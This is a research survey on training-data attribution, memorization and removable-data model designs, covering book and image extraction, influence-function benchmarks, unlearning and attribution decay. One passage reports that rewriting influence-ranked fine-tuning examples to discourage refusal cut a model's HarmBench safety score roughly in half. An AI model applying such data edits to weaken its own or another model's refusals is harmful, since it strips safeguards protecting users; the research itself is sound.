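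With these plain requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. The other two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, refused. These figures come from the best single runs on a book already known to be heavily memorized. Earlier researchers had reproduced nearly all of it from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public parameters. The team tried thirteen books, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. The results show that commercial models can retain more than scattered phrases, but they don't give a rate for books in general.

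### Extracting images and music

The best-known study of images is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set of 160 million and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption. Each picture started from new random noise, which normally makes the results differ, so they looked for captions that gave at least ten nearly identical pictures. Among those pictures they found near-copies of 107 training images, most of which appeared at least 100 times in the training set.

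They also tested Imagen, a larger model from Google, with the 1,000 most duplicated captions, and extracted 23 images. They then tried unusual images. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000, while Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, and those 3 had no duplicates in the training data.

Carlini and colleagues compared about a million pictures generated by small models trained on CIFAR-10 with the training set. Pixel distance between images was misleading, because nearly all the closest pairs showed plain blue skies or green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 away from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close. A memorized picture was 0.07 away from its nearest match, while almost all the other training images were more than 0.2 away. They therefore divided each distance by the average distance to the 50 nearest training images. This revealed 1,280 extracted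 images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that the text prompt affects copying about as much as duplicates in the training data do, and that copying is much less frequent in models that don't use prompts. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that copies of part of an image are harder to detect than copies of the whole, so counts of near-identical pictures probably miss some copying.

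Kim and colleagues found that whether a music model reproduces its training data can depend on the prompt. Apart from the second copies of prompt recordings, they found only one reproduction among their 994 parts. It recurred in all eight further attempts when they gave the model the same accompaniment as in training, but never when they removed the accompaniment. A search that finds no copies in a sample of outputs can therefore miss material that the model would reproduce with a different prompt.

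In July 2026, a Munich court ruled that models from the music company Suno had memorized and reproduced six musical works, but the judgment is not final.

### Showing the matches to users

OLMoTrace lets users click on a highlighted phrase, read a training document that contains it and often find the original web page. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the documents were on topic, after checking that its judgments mostly matched a human expert's. In the final version, 63% of the top documents were relevant. This is a reasonable test of a search tool, but a document can be on topic without having influenced the answer.

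Julia Barnett and Bryan Pardo at Northwestern University have worked on a similar interface for musicians, based on their search of audio embeddings. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Centering sound artists in generative music* (2024), the interface was meant to flag generated music that closely resembles a training clip, and let users listen to the clip and decide whether to rework their piece. Pardo worried that people who use these models can't tell whether they are copying someone.

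*Lay Stakeholder Centric Sociotechnical Mechanisms For Addressing the Impacts of Generative AI* (Barnett, 2025) outlines a study with musicians and non-musicians to measure how much better informed the interface makes them about what they have created. A musician who hears a close match can avoid releasing something too similar, whether or not the model learned from that clip. Paying the clip's composer for influencing the music would require evidence of that influence, which the match doesn't provide.

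## Tests of attribution on language models with known sources

Researchers can check whether an attribution method finds the right training data only if they already know which data that is. They rarely know this for ordinary corpora, so they create test cases by planting invented facts in the training data, or by training one model with certain data and another without it.

### Reasons for doubt

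Influence functions performed poorly in most of Li and colleagues' tests. They attribute this partly to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and to fine-tuning that may stop before it reaches a minimum. Better approximations and longer training could reduce these problems. They consider the loose connection between a model's parameters and its behaviour more fundamental, because it comes from the definition of influence.

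Other doubts come from fact tracing, in which a method has to find the training documents that state a fact the model got right. Chang and colleagues found that keyword search with BM25 did this much better than their gradient method. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, supporting documents were among the 500 most influential for only 30–55% of factual queries.

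But these tests measure support, which can differ from causal influence. A page that gives Marie Curie's birthplace supports the answer "Warsaw", but it has little influence if the model could already predict the city before it was trained on that page.

### Removing every statement of a fact

Retraining can show how much the training examples that influence an output differ from those that support it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tried this on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark from Akyürek and colleagues that labels the training examples stating each fact. It has about 1.56 million examples, each a sentence with part blanked out. The team fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on all of them and chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

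The benchmark labels 11,522 examples as stating these facts. Yu and colleagues removed that many examples, selected in different ways, and fine-tuned the original model again after each removal. Models fine-tuned with no examples removed got an average of 86% of the 50 facts right.

| Examples removed | Average share of each fact's statements removed | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
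| All examples labelled as stating the facts | 100% | 9 |
| Top-ranked by BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Top-ranked by EK-FAC | 17% | 30 |

The examples EK-FAC selected did not include most of the statements, but removing those examples damaged the model's answers over three times as much as removing every statement. EK-FAC did much worse than BM25 at fact tracing, but it was better at finding the data that the model's answers depended on.

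Removing the examples ranked highest by EK-FAC also lowered accuracy by 11 points on facts of the same kinds outside the original 50, compared with 1 point after removing the statements. Yu and colleagues explain that some of the top-ranked examples teach the pattern of answers for a kind of fact. These examples have a causal influence on the model, but they would not help a reader check where Curie was born.

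It is still odd that the model kept most of the facts after every labelled statement of them was removed. The labels may be incomplete. It is also likely that mT5-small had already picked up many of the facts from its original training data and needed fine-tuning mostly to learn how to answer. In that case, the test cannot show where the knowledge first came from.

### Training with and without a grammatical pattern

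Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by training their models from scratch. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern, then compared the two on pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. A model passed a pair if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The attribution tests used only the pairs that the full model passed and the filtered model failed, because the removed sentences had probably made the difference on those pairs.

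An attribution method then had to find the sentences with the pattern. The researchers scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, which cancels out whatever the two have in common. For the pair "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", a training sentence about an injured boy might have an influence of 0.3 on both, for a score of 0. One that uses "himself" correctly might have influences of 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of 0.2.

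The table gives the results for the study's largest training set, which has 5.6 billion tokens. The attribution method is K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction.

| Pattern | Correct and incorrect examples | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Share of top ten with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantity | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% | 91% | 86% |
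| Words that need a negation or similar context | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% | 54% | 51% |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% | 45% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75% | 50% | 30% |

K-FAC did better than TrackStar and a plain comparison of gradients on all four patterns. BM25, a keyword search, found reflexive pronouns perfectly because it can look for the word "himself". It matched K-FAC on "which" questions but did worse on the other two patterns.

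The last column probably understates how well K-FAC did. Many of the other top-ranked sentences contained part of the pattern, such as "the boy hurt his knee" rather than "the boy hurt himself", and a model could plausibly learn from these too. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* by William Dai and three colleagues, that tested this by retraining. Removing the most influential sentences that lacked the full pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

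The method also needs a suitable incorrect sentence for comparison. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone, the results were similar for "there are" and "which", but much worse for reflexives and words that need a negation. Someone tracing an ordinary chatbot answer would have to decide what the model might have written instead.

### Training with and without a fact

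Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each linking two names that occurred together in at least ten sentences. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer above every alternative, usually dozens, in three wordings. The model had learned 659 of the facts by this measure.

For these 659, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that contained both names. They also removed sentences containing only one of the names, unless that name was very common. A model trained on the remaining text still answered 398 of the 659 correctly. Some of those answers may have come from related facts or from how common each answer was.

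The attribution test used the 261 facts that the filtered model could no longer reproduce. With the best method, only about a quarter of the top ten sentences contained both names from the fact. That is far better than chance among 5 million sentences, but most of the results didn't state the fact. With K-FAC, 66% of the top-ranked sentences contained just one of the names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these fragments on a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short sentence.

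The filtered model also got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. The researchers suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to wrongly give Warsaw as the answer to questions about other capitals. So many gains suggest that some of the 261 facts were lost for reasons other than missing evidence. Each model was trained only once, so the experiment can't show how many.

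### Tracing invented facts

Yu and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty by inventing the facts. In their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), they added new tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on documents about 50 invented functions. Each function has one fixed result, so f7 might return v7 for every number. Because both tokens were new, the model could have learned the connection only from these documents.

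Another language model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test code and cheat sheets. The test questions had a different format, such as "The output of f7(67) is", and used numbers that never appeared as inputs in those documents. If N documents describe a function, recall is the share of them that the method ranks among its top N. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.02 for every N.

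| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, standard vectors | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, longer vectors | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Compression accounts for much of the collapse of standard TRAK, so the collapse is not strong evidence that repetition makes attribution fail. Standard TRAK reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers per gradient, TRAK still found about half of the documents when there were 50 per function.

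Yu and colleagues also kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one document per function, but only 4 times when there were 50 per function. The lower recall could come partly from fewer repetitions.

They then added as many distractors as documents. Each distractor used the format of the test question but described a different function, as in "The output of g7(12) is v7". TRAK's recall fell to almost zero at every N, and EK-FAC's average recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06. BM25's recall still averaged 0.96, because only the real documents contained the name of the right function.

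### Recovering the lost signal

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss that the methods use to compute gradients. This is usually the ordinary training loss, −log p, also called cross-entropy, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. They compared it with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). The gradients of the two point in the same direction but differ in size:

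gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

The cross-entropy gradient is half the size of the log-odds gradient when the model predicts a token with p = 0.5, and only 1% of its size at p = 0.99. A model that has learned f7 well predicts v7 confidently wherever the documents state the result, so the tokens it learned the fact from have some of the smallest gradients.

Adding up the scores of all the tokens makes this worse. Suppose that, with log-odds, the token v7 adds 1 to a document's score, while each of 200 irrelevant tokens randomly adds or subtracts 0.05. Together these typically shift the total by about 0.7. If the model predicts v7 with p = 0.99 and the other tokens with p = 0.5, cross-entropy reduces v7's contribution to 0.01 but the random shift only to about 0.35, so the useful signal becomes far smaller than the noise.

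With log-odds, the signal is 1 and the noise is 0.7, so the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents still overlap somewhat. Yu and colleagues therefore average only the ten highest token scores in each document. In this example, the document containing v7 would score (1 + 9 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.145, and an irrelevant one would score 0.05.

Each change helped, but they worked best together. The following results use the simplest gradient method, which multiplies the query's gradient by the document's without correcting for curvature. There were 50 documents per function, plus distractors.

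| Tokens used | Recall with cross-entropy | Recall with log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ten highest-scoring | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Across six methods and all versions of the benchmark, the two changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. TRAK needed a slightly different fix because it already uses log-odds gradients but then multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. This multiplier was less than 0.01 for the memorized documents and nearly 0.2 for the distractors, which gave the distractors a large advantage.

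The new loss also improved the retraining results on FTRACE-TREX. When the model was retrained without the top-ranked examples, accuracy fell by 40 points instead of 8 for TRAK and by 44 instead of 30 for EK-FAC. Choosing the top tokens made little further difference. The new loss can therefore find data with more causal influence, as well as documents that mention the right token.

A second CATT task was harder. Its invented rules sort objects into two queues, for example by sending suitcases with a red strap to the Birch queue. The questions used different nouns and new combinations of properties. EK-FAC's average recall rose from 0.19 to 0.55 with both changes, still well below BM25's 1.00.

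### Limits of the tools and limits in principle

These improvements required no new information about how the model was trained. Recall on the invented functions had been low because the usual calculations obscured evidence that was already in the gradients.

In theory, the inverse Hessian should restore much of the signal that cross-entropy loses. For a simple yes-or-no prediction, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p and the curvature to p(1 − p), so dividing the gradient by the curvature cancels 1 − p. This may be why EK-FAC, which estimates the curvature, improved so much when Yu and colleagues kept cross-entropy and only selected the top tokens. Its average recall with distractors rose from 0.06 to 0.87, while that of the method without curvature rose from 0 to 0.14.

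The log-odds score has a weaker theoretical basis as an estimate of the leave-one-out effect, because training minimises cross-entropy. The main reason to use it is that it works in these tests. It may work less well on pretraining data, since CATT covers only fine-tuning on one kind of task with single-token answers. The fine-tuning was also unusually disruptive. In the versions the researchers checked, it lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 20% and 34%.

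The training documents would still be redundant even if attribution methods scored better. In the version without distractors, models trained on only five documents per function answered every question correctly, so removing 45 of the 50 documents might change none of the answers. A method that found all 50 would therefore list documents that each probably have a leave-one-out effect of zero on the answer.

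### When keyword search has less to match

BM25 did so well on CATT partly because the right documents contained unusual names or other words from the question. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage in *DATE-LM* by replacing names in the supporting training texts with related but incorrect ones, such as Google instead of Microsoft. The altered texts stated a consistent but false set of facts and shared fewer words with the queries.

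Gradient methods then beat BM25, a keyword search method. For Llama 3.1 8B, comparing gradients by cosine similarity found 63% of the supporting texts in the top 50, against 31% for BM25. Comparing the model's internal representations also found 63%, so computing gradients was not always worth the extra effort. For the smaller Pythia-1B, gradients found 49% and BM25 found 31%. BM25's earlier wins seem to have depended heavily on how many words the test questions shared with their sources. Jiao and colleagues also report that removing the texts found by attribution methods and retraining caused the largest changes in the models' factual predictions.

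In another DATE-LM test, methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Jiao and colleagues scored each method on a scale where 1 means it ranks every unsafe example above every harmless one. With Llama 3.2 1B, a gradient method called LESS scored 0.70. When they included safe refusals of harmful requests among the harmless examples, its score fell to 0.48. A refusal should make a harmful answer less likely, but LESS often ranked refusals as sources of harmful behaviour, apparently because they resembled the unsafe examples in style and topic. The score of Llama Guard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. Developers who want to clean a dataset may do better to look for harmful text directly than to trace harmful outputs.

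### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

Attribution can also fail when the goal is to change behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their predicted effect on a model's tendency to admit that it can't answer a question. The study took the top and bottom 2.5% of examples and deleted them, doubled their training weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses. It then retrained the models in the same data order and compared the results with those of making the same changes to random examples.

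Across four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting or upweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples changed behaviour in the intended direction, and did so more than rewriting random examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo 2 7B. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where higher means safer. The unchanged model scored 0.841.

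| Change to the examples | Examples ranked as most encouraging refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting these examples did not lower the score by more than deleting random examples, and doubling their weight did not raise it. Both should have happened if the examples were especially important for teaching refusal, although the differences are small enough to be noise. Rewriting them to discourage refusal lowered the score far more than rewriting random examples. The choice of examples mattered less on another set of harmful prompts, where the same rewriting lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334 for the selected examples and 0.346 for random ones.

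The researchers conclude that influence functions can find useful examples to edit even when reweighting them achieves little. This is convincing for developers who want to change a model, but rewriting a response teaches the model something new, so it doesn't show what the original response contributed. Deletion is closer to a test of causal influence. On FTRACE-TREX, deleting less than 1% of the training examples made the model lose many specific facts. Refusal is a more general behaviour that many examples can teach, so the model could probably still learn it from the examples that remained. Developers therefore couldn't conclude from the ranking that the model refuses because of the examples it identifies.

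## Models built so that training data can be removed

Attribution methods have to estimate what a model would do without some of its training data. Developers can avoid the need for this estimate by training a model as separate parts, each on a different selection of the data. To remove one artist's work, they switch off every part that trained on it. The remaining parts never trained on that work, so none of its causal influence is left. Dai and Gifford call such a model ablatable, and built one that generates images.

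### Giving each artist a code

Dai and Gifford train each part of the model on about half of the artists, in overlapping selections. Each artist has a code of 0s and 1s that determines which parts train on the artist's work, and all codes contain the same number of 1s. Training one part per artist would make removal easy, but a part trained on a few dozen paintings would generate poor images. If each part trained on a separate group of artists, switching off a part to remove one artist would remove the whole group.

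With four parts and two 1s in each code, there are six possible codes, enough for six artists:

| Artist | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing artist A means switching off parts 1 and 2. Part 3 still has the work of B, D and F, and part 4 has the work of C, E and F, so every other artist's work remains in at least one part.

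This works for any pair of artists. Removing A would remove B completely only if every part trained on B's work had also trained on A's. Since both codes have two 1s, they would then be identical, but no two artists share a code. The method could fail if codes had different numbers of 1s. For example, removing A would also completely remove an artist with the code 1000.

The number of available codes grows very quickly. If half of the n digits in each code are 1s, there are

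n! / ((n/2)!)²

codes, which is 6 for four parts and 705,432 for 22. Most of Dai and Gifford's ensembles had 22 parts, and the largest number of units they had to cover was 50,000 single images.

### Generating an image with parts switched off

Each part of this diffusion ensemble is a complete diffusion model. At every denoising step, all the parts receive the same noisy image and predict its noise, and the software averages their predictions. Suppose the four parts in the example predict 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 for one pixel. The full ensemble uses the average, 0.35. Without artist A, it uses the average of parts 3 and 4, which is 0.3. The software repeats this for 50 steps from the same starting noise to produce the image that the model generates without A. On Dai and Gifford's project page, readers can try this by removing any of 384 handwritten digits from a small model.

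The ablated model contains no trace of A, but it is also smaller than an ensemble retrained without A, as Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* Retraining would again produce four parts, with parts 1 and 2 trained on their remaining artists. Ablation leaves only two parts, which also weakens the influence of B, C, D and E. The image may therefore change because the model lost those parts, but if it stays the same, A's work was almost certainly not needed for it.

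Dai and Gifford compared ablation with retraining, using 384 small training images. For each of 1,024 generated images, they listed the eight training images that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists overlapped for 272 images with ablation and for 283 with retraining, against about 159 expected by chance. The two methods gave similar results overall, but they may still give different results for a particular image.

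The codes guarantee only that one unit at a time can be removed safely. In the example, removing both A and F would switch off all four parts. With 22 parts, removing two artists leaves five or six parts on average, and removing three leaves fewer than three. The scheme is therefore good for studying influence but poor for letting many artists withdraw their work. Codes with fewer 1s help somewhat but cover fewer units. One of Dai and Gifford's ensembles had 20 parts, each trained on about a tenth of the data, for 190 groups of images. There are exactly 190 codes of length 20 with two 1s, so removing a group would leave 18 parts.

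### What the ensemble costs

Each image is used to train as many parts as its code has 1s. With eleven 1s, training takes about 11 times as much computation as training one model the size of one part, if both make the same number of passes through their data. Retraining would take far more computation, because it would require 2,108 additional models for the artists behind the 50,000 images that Dai and Gifford used from ArtBench, a collection of artworks.

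Generation takes more computation, however. The full ensemble runs 22 models at each step, and an ablated one runs 11. Making one picture and all 2,108 versions of it takes as much computation as making 23,210 pictures with a single model, about 11 times as much as with retrained models. For the sets with 50,000 units, generating all the versions of one picture took a few days.

Dai and Gifford also tried a shortcut that measures how the picture changes when the weight of each part in the average changes slightly, then extrapolates to a weight of zero. They report that its estimates match actual ablation well. But in the test on 384 images, its list overlapped with the list of lookalikes 838 times out of 1,024, about three times as often as the list from actual ablation did. The shortcut seems biased towards training images that resemble the output, so it can't fully replace the exact calculation.

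To check image quality, Dai and Gifford trained 24 single models on the same data as their 24 ensembles. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. The scores rarely differed by much more than a factor of two in either direction, and the ensembles did relatively better with more data. These are some of the scores from their 2024 paper:

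| Training images | Number | Ensemble | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 8,192 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Faces of celebrities | 15,365 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| Faces of celebrities | 162,770 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Faces in artworks | 1,336 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| ArtBench | 50,000 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

When trained on little data, the ensembles often produced blurry images. The comparison also somewhat favours the ensembles, because a single model trained with as much computation as all 22 parts combined might have scored better.

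Removal is exact only if the parts share no component that was trained on the removed data. For artworks and some of the faces, the ensembles worked on images compressed by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that the autoencoder's enormous training set may include some of the same images. For other ensembles of faces, they trained their own autoencoder on separate photographs, which avoids the problem.

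### Retraining only the affected part

The idea of isolating data in separate parts is older and came from privacy law. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes SISA, a method meant to let companies delete a person's data from a model without retraining all of it. SISA divides the training data into shards that don't overlap and trains a separate model on each. The models then vote on the answer. When someone asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model for that person's shard, using the shard's remaining data.

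SISA also divides each shard into slices and adds them to training one at a time, saving the model before each addition. Retraining can then start from the last version saved before the deleted data was added. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and the correct label was among the model's top five guesses 19 percentage points less often. A model trained on a twentieth of the data can be much weaker when the task is hard, though starting from a pretrained model reduced the loss on ImageNet.

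*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) adapts SISA to fine-tuned language models. The method trains the layers added for fine-tuning one after another on a growing set of slices. When data must be deleted, developers can switch off the layers trained on it instead of retraining immediately. The method can delete only fine-tuning data, because all the added layers depend on the same pretrained model.

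### Separate parts on a shared image model

A shared pretrained model makes it practical to train a separate part for each data source, since each part only has to learn what is distinctive about its source. *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an early image model with separate parameters for each source. The model also uses a common set of training data considered safe, to help the parts work together.

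Murata and colleagues worked out when removing a source from such a model gives exactly the same images as rebuilding the model without that source. Each part must depend only on its own source's data and on settings fixed in advance. The rule that combines the parts must also be fixed in advance, and can use only the prompt, the image in progress and the remaining parts.

The second requirement is easy to break. If developers train a selector on all the sources to decide which parts a prompt needs, and later remove one artist's part, the selector still reflects that artist's data. When Murata and colleagues tested this, the selector's weights differed from those of a retrained selector for every image, even when the prompt was unrelated to the removed source.

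The software avoids the problem by scoring each source separately. The sources are four imaginary artists and five invented characters, and each has its own part added to Stable Diffusion XL. Each part is a LoRA, a small set of changes to the base model's parameters, stored with statistics about the source's captions. The software compares the prompt with those statistics to score each source, and a fixed formula turns the scores into weights for the parts. If a prompt names a character in a mountain scene, the character's part and that of an artist who paints mountains can both get large weights.

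For such prompts, the best version drew the right character in a suitable style 64% of the time, compared with 21% for a single LoRA trained on all nine sources and 0% when every part had equal weight. Removal was bit-for-bit exact in every test. The tests checked only the combining step, because the comparison models reused the stored LoRAs, but exactness in the rest of the process follows from training each LoRA separately.

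Unlike in the diffusion ensemble, removing one source leaves all the other parts in place, so any number of artists can withdraw. But the guarantee doesn't cover the base model. If a painter's work was in Stable Diffusion XL's training data, removing her LoRA would leave whatever the base model had learned from her work. The experiments can't show how much this matters, because Stable Diffusion XL itself generated the imaginary artists' pictures.

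### Language models with removable experts

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar division to text. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain several alternative networks, called experts, and a router chooses which experts process each token. Ai2 and its partners first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner then takes a copy, keeps the public expert and the attention layers fixed, and trains a new expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The owner also trains a vector that the router uses to recognise suitable text. Combining the experts requires no further training, and an owner can withdraw by deleting its expert and vector.

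The full model has 37 billion parameters, with one expert for public data and seven for news, code, academic papers and other data from simulated owners. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Deleting the news expert made the full model worse at writing news but hardly affected other tasks.

Keeping the data separate lowered performance somewhat. A smaller version with four experts averaged 47.8 on a shorter list of tasks, compared with 51.5 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together. The ordinary model used about twice as much computation, though. With equal computation, and therefore half the data, it averaged 46.3.

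After combining the experts in their main FlexOlmo model, Shi and colleagues adjusted its router with public texts chosen to resemble each owner's private data. The router therefore depends indirectly on all the owners, so the claim by Shi and colleagues that deleting an expert guarantees its data is gone is too strong for this model. Murata and colleagues conclude that their conditions cover FlexOlmo only without this step, but they didn't measure how much difference it makes. Skipping it lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3, which seems a small loss in exchange for exact removal.

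Even then, all the experts depend on the public model's attention layers, which mix their sources because they were trained in the ordinary way on a trillion tokens of web text. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to remove news from that text, but quotations and copies of articles on other kinds of pages could easily have remained. Each expert also mixes its own data, so to remove one newspaper, the owner of the news expert would have to retrain it, much as in SISA.

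### Partial separation within one network

A separate expert for every website or author would be impractical, so some researchers assign smaller parts of a network to each source. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) gives each repeated document its own set of neurons, which are active only when the model trains on that document. The model also has shared neurons that are trained on all documents. A document's wording should collect in its own neurons, because training on other documents keeps overwriting it in the shared ones.

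They tested this on language models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Switching off the documents' own neurons closed over half of the gap in loss between repeated documents and new ones, so much of the memorized text may have remained in the shared neurons. They also tried a stricter division, in which repeated documents could change only their own neurons. The model then learned less in general, and removing those neurons damaged its other predictions because the rest of the network had adapted to them. The same three researchers' *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to whole sources. Murata and colleagues note that its results are close, but not identical, to those of retraining.

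In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead wanted one model that could answer questions about, say, virology for trusted users but not for others. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject. Text on that subject always trains its module and sometimes also trains the shared core, about half the time in their main test on real data.

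Switching off a module has nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. In a test on children's stories, a model with its module for deadline stories switched off predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through training. The figure was 65% for a model that had never trained on them. GRAM's results were also close to those of data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and one training run replaced five. These results are good evidence that GRAM restricts what a model can do, but they can't show that a particular answer was unaffected by the removed texts, because those texts also changed the core.

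### Removing any document from a language model

FlexOlmo without the router adjustment is an ablatable language model for the seven datasets added to its base. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a language model that is ablatable for its entire training set.

Dai and Gifford's codes would work for text in principle. Each part would be a complete language model, and the software would average the models' next-token probabilities. Shi and colleagues tested a similar way of combining models, which scored an average of 47.6 on their 31 tasks, though their models all started from the same public model.

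Covering the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would take 35 parts, with seventeen 1s in each document's code. If each part were as large as the original model, training would take about 17 times as much computation and generating text about 35 times as much. Smaller parts would need less computation but would probably produce worse text. Few developers would accept that much extra computation to remove one document at a time, especially since Dai and Gifford found that removing a single image or artist from a large training set usually changes the output very little.

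## Why attribution to single images, people or artists weakens with scale

Dai and Gifford built their ensembles to measure how much a generated picture depends on any one source. In August 2026 they reported in *Nature Communications* that this dependence shrinks as the training set grows, which they call attribution decay. With enough data, they could often remove any one image, person or artist and still get nearly the same picture. More accurate influence functions would not solve this, because the leave-one-out effect they estimate is itself close to zero.

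### The counterfactual radius

To test a generated picture, Dai and Gifford make a new version of it for each unit of training data. Each version leaves out a different unit and keeps the prompt and the noise the same. The counterfactual radius is the largest distance between the original picture and any of these versions:

radius of y = largest value of d(y, y₋ᵤ) over all units u

Here y is the original picture, y₋ᵤ is the version made without unit u, and d measures the distance between two images. Suppose a model was trained on the work of four artists, and removing them one at a time moves a picture by 3, 1, 40 and 2. The radius is 40, and the third artist clearly mattered. If the distances were 3, 1, 4 and 2, the radius would be 4, and removing any one artist would have left the picture much the same.

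They measure distance in two main ways. Pixel distance compares the colour values of two images at every point, after scaling all images to the same size. Distance in meaning compares the images' embeddings from OpenCLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and captions. Shifting a face slightly to the left may produce a large pixel distance but a very small distance in meaning.

### How the radius changed with more data

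Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images, drawn from seven public collections of digits, clothing, small photographs, faces and artworks. They computed the radius for 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble and took the average. The averages roughly follow a power law,

average radius ≈ c × n^(−k)

where n is the number of training images and c and k are positive constants. On such a curve, every tenfold increase in data divides the radius by the same factor. The fit has an R² of 0.85 for pixel distance and 0.59 for distance in meaning. R² is the share of the variation between ensembles that the curve accounts for, so the size of the training set explains much less of the variation in meaning.

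The overall curve also mixes different kinds of pictures. The smallest sets contained only digits or clothing and the largest contained only faces, so some of the trend could come from the subject matter. It is therefore useful to compare ensembles with the same kind of unit, which was a single image in 16 ensembles, every image of one person in six, and everything by one artist in two. In all three groups, the radius was significantly smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest.

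The evidence is weakest for artists because it comes from only two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 artworks by 744 artists and the other on 50,000 artworks by 2,108 artists. Removing an artist changed the generated images less with the larger set, even though it took away an average of 24 works, compared with about two from the smaller set. But the sets differ in more than size, because the smaller one contains only faces cropped from artworks, while the larger one contains many kinds of artwork.

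### Checking other explanations

Dai and Gifford tested several other possible reasons for the trend:

| Possible objection | Test |
|---|---|
| The ensemble design causes the decay | 1,282 ordinary models trained from scratch, on 256 or 1,024 digits |
| Each removal takes a smaller share of a larger set | Digits divided into 96 groups at every size, from 256 to 8,192 images |
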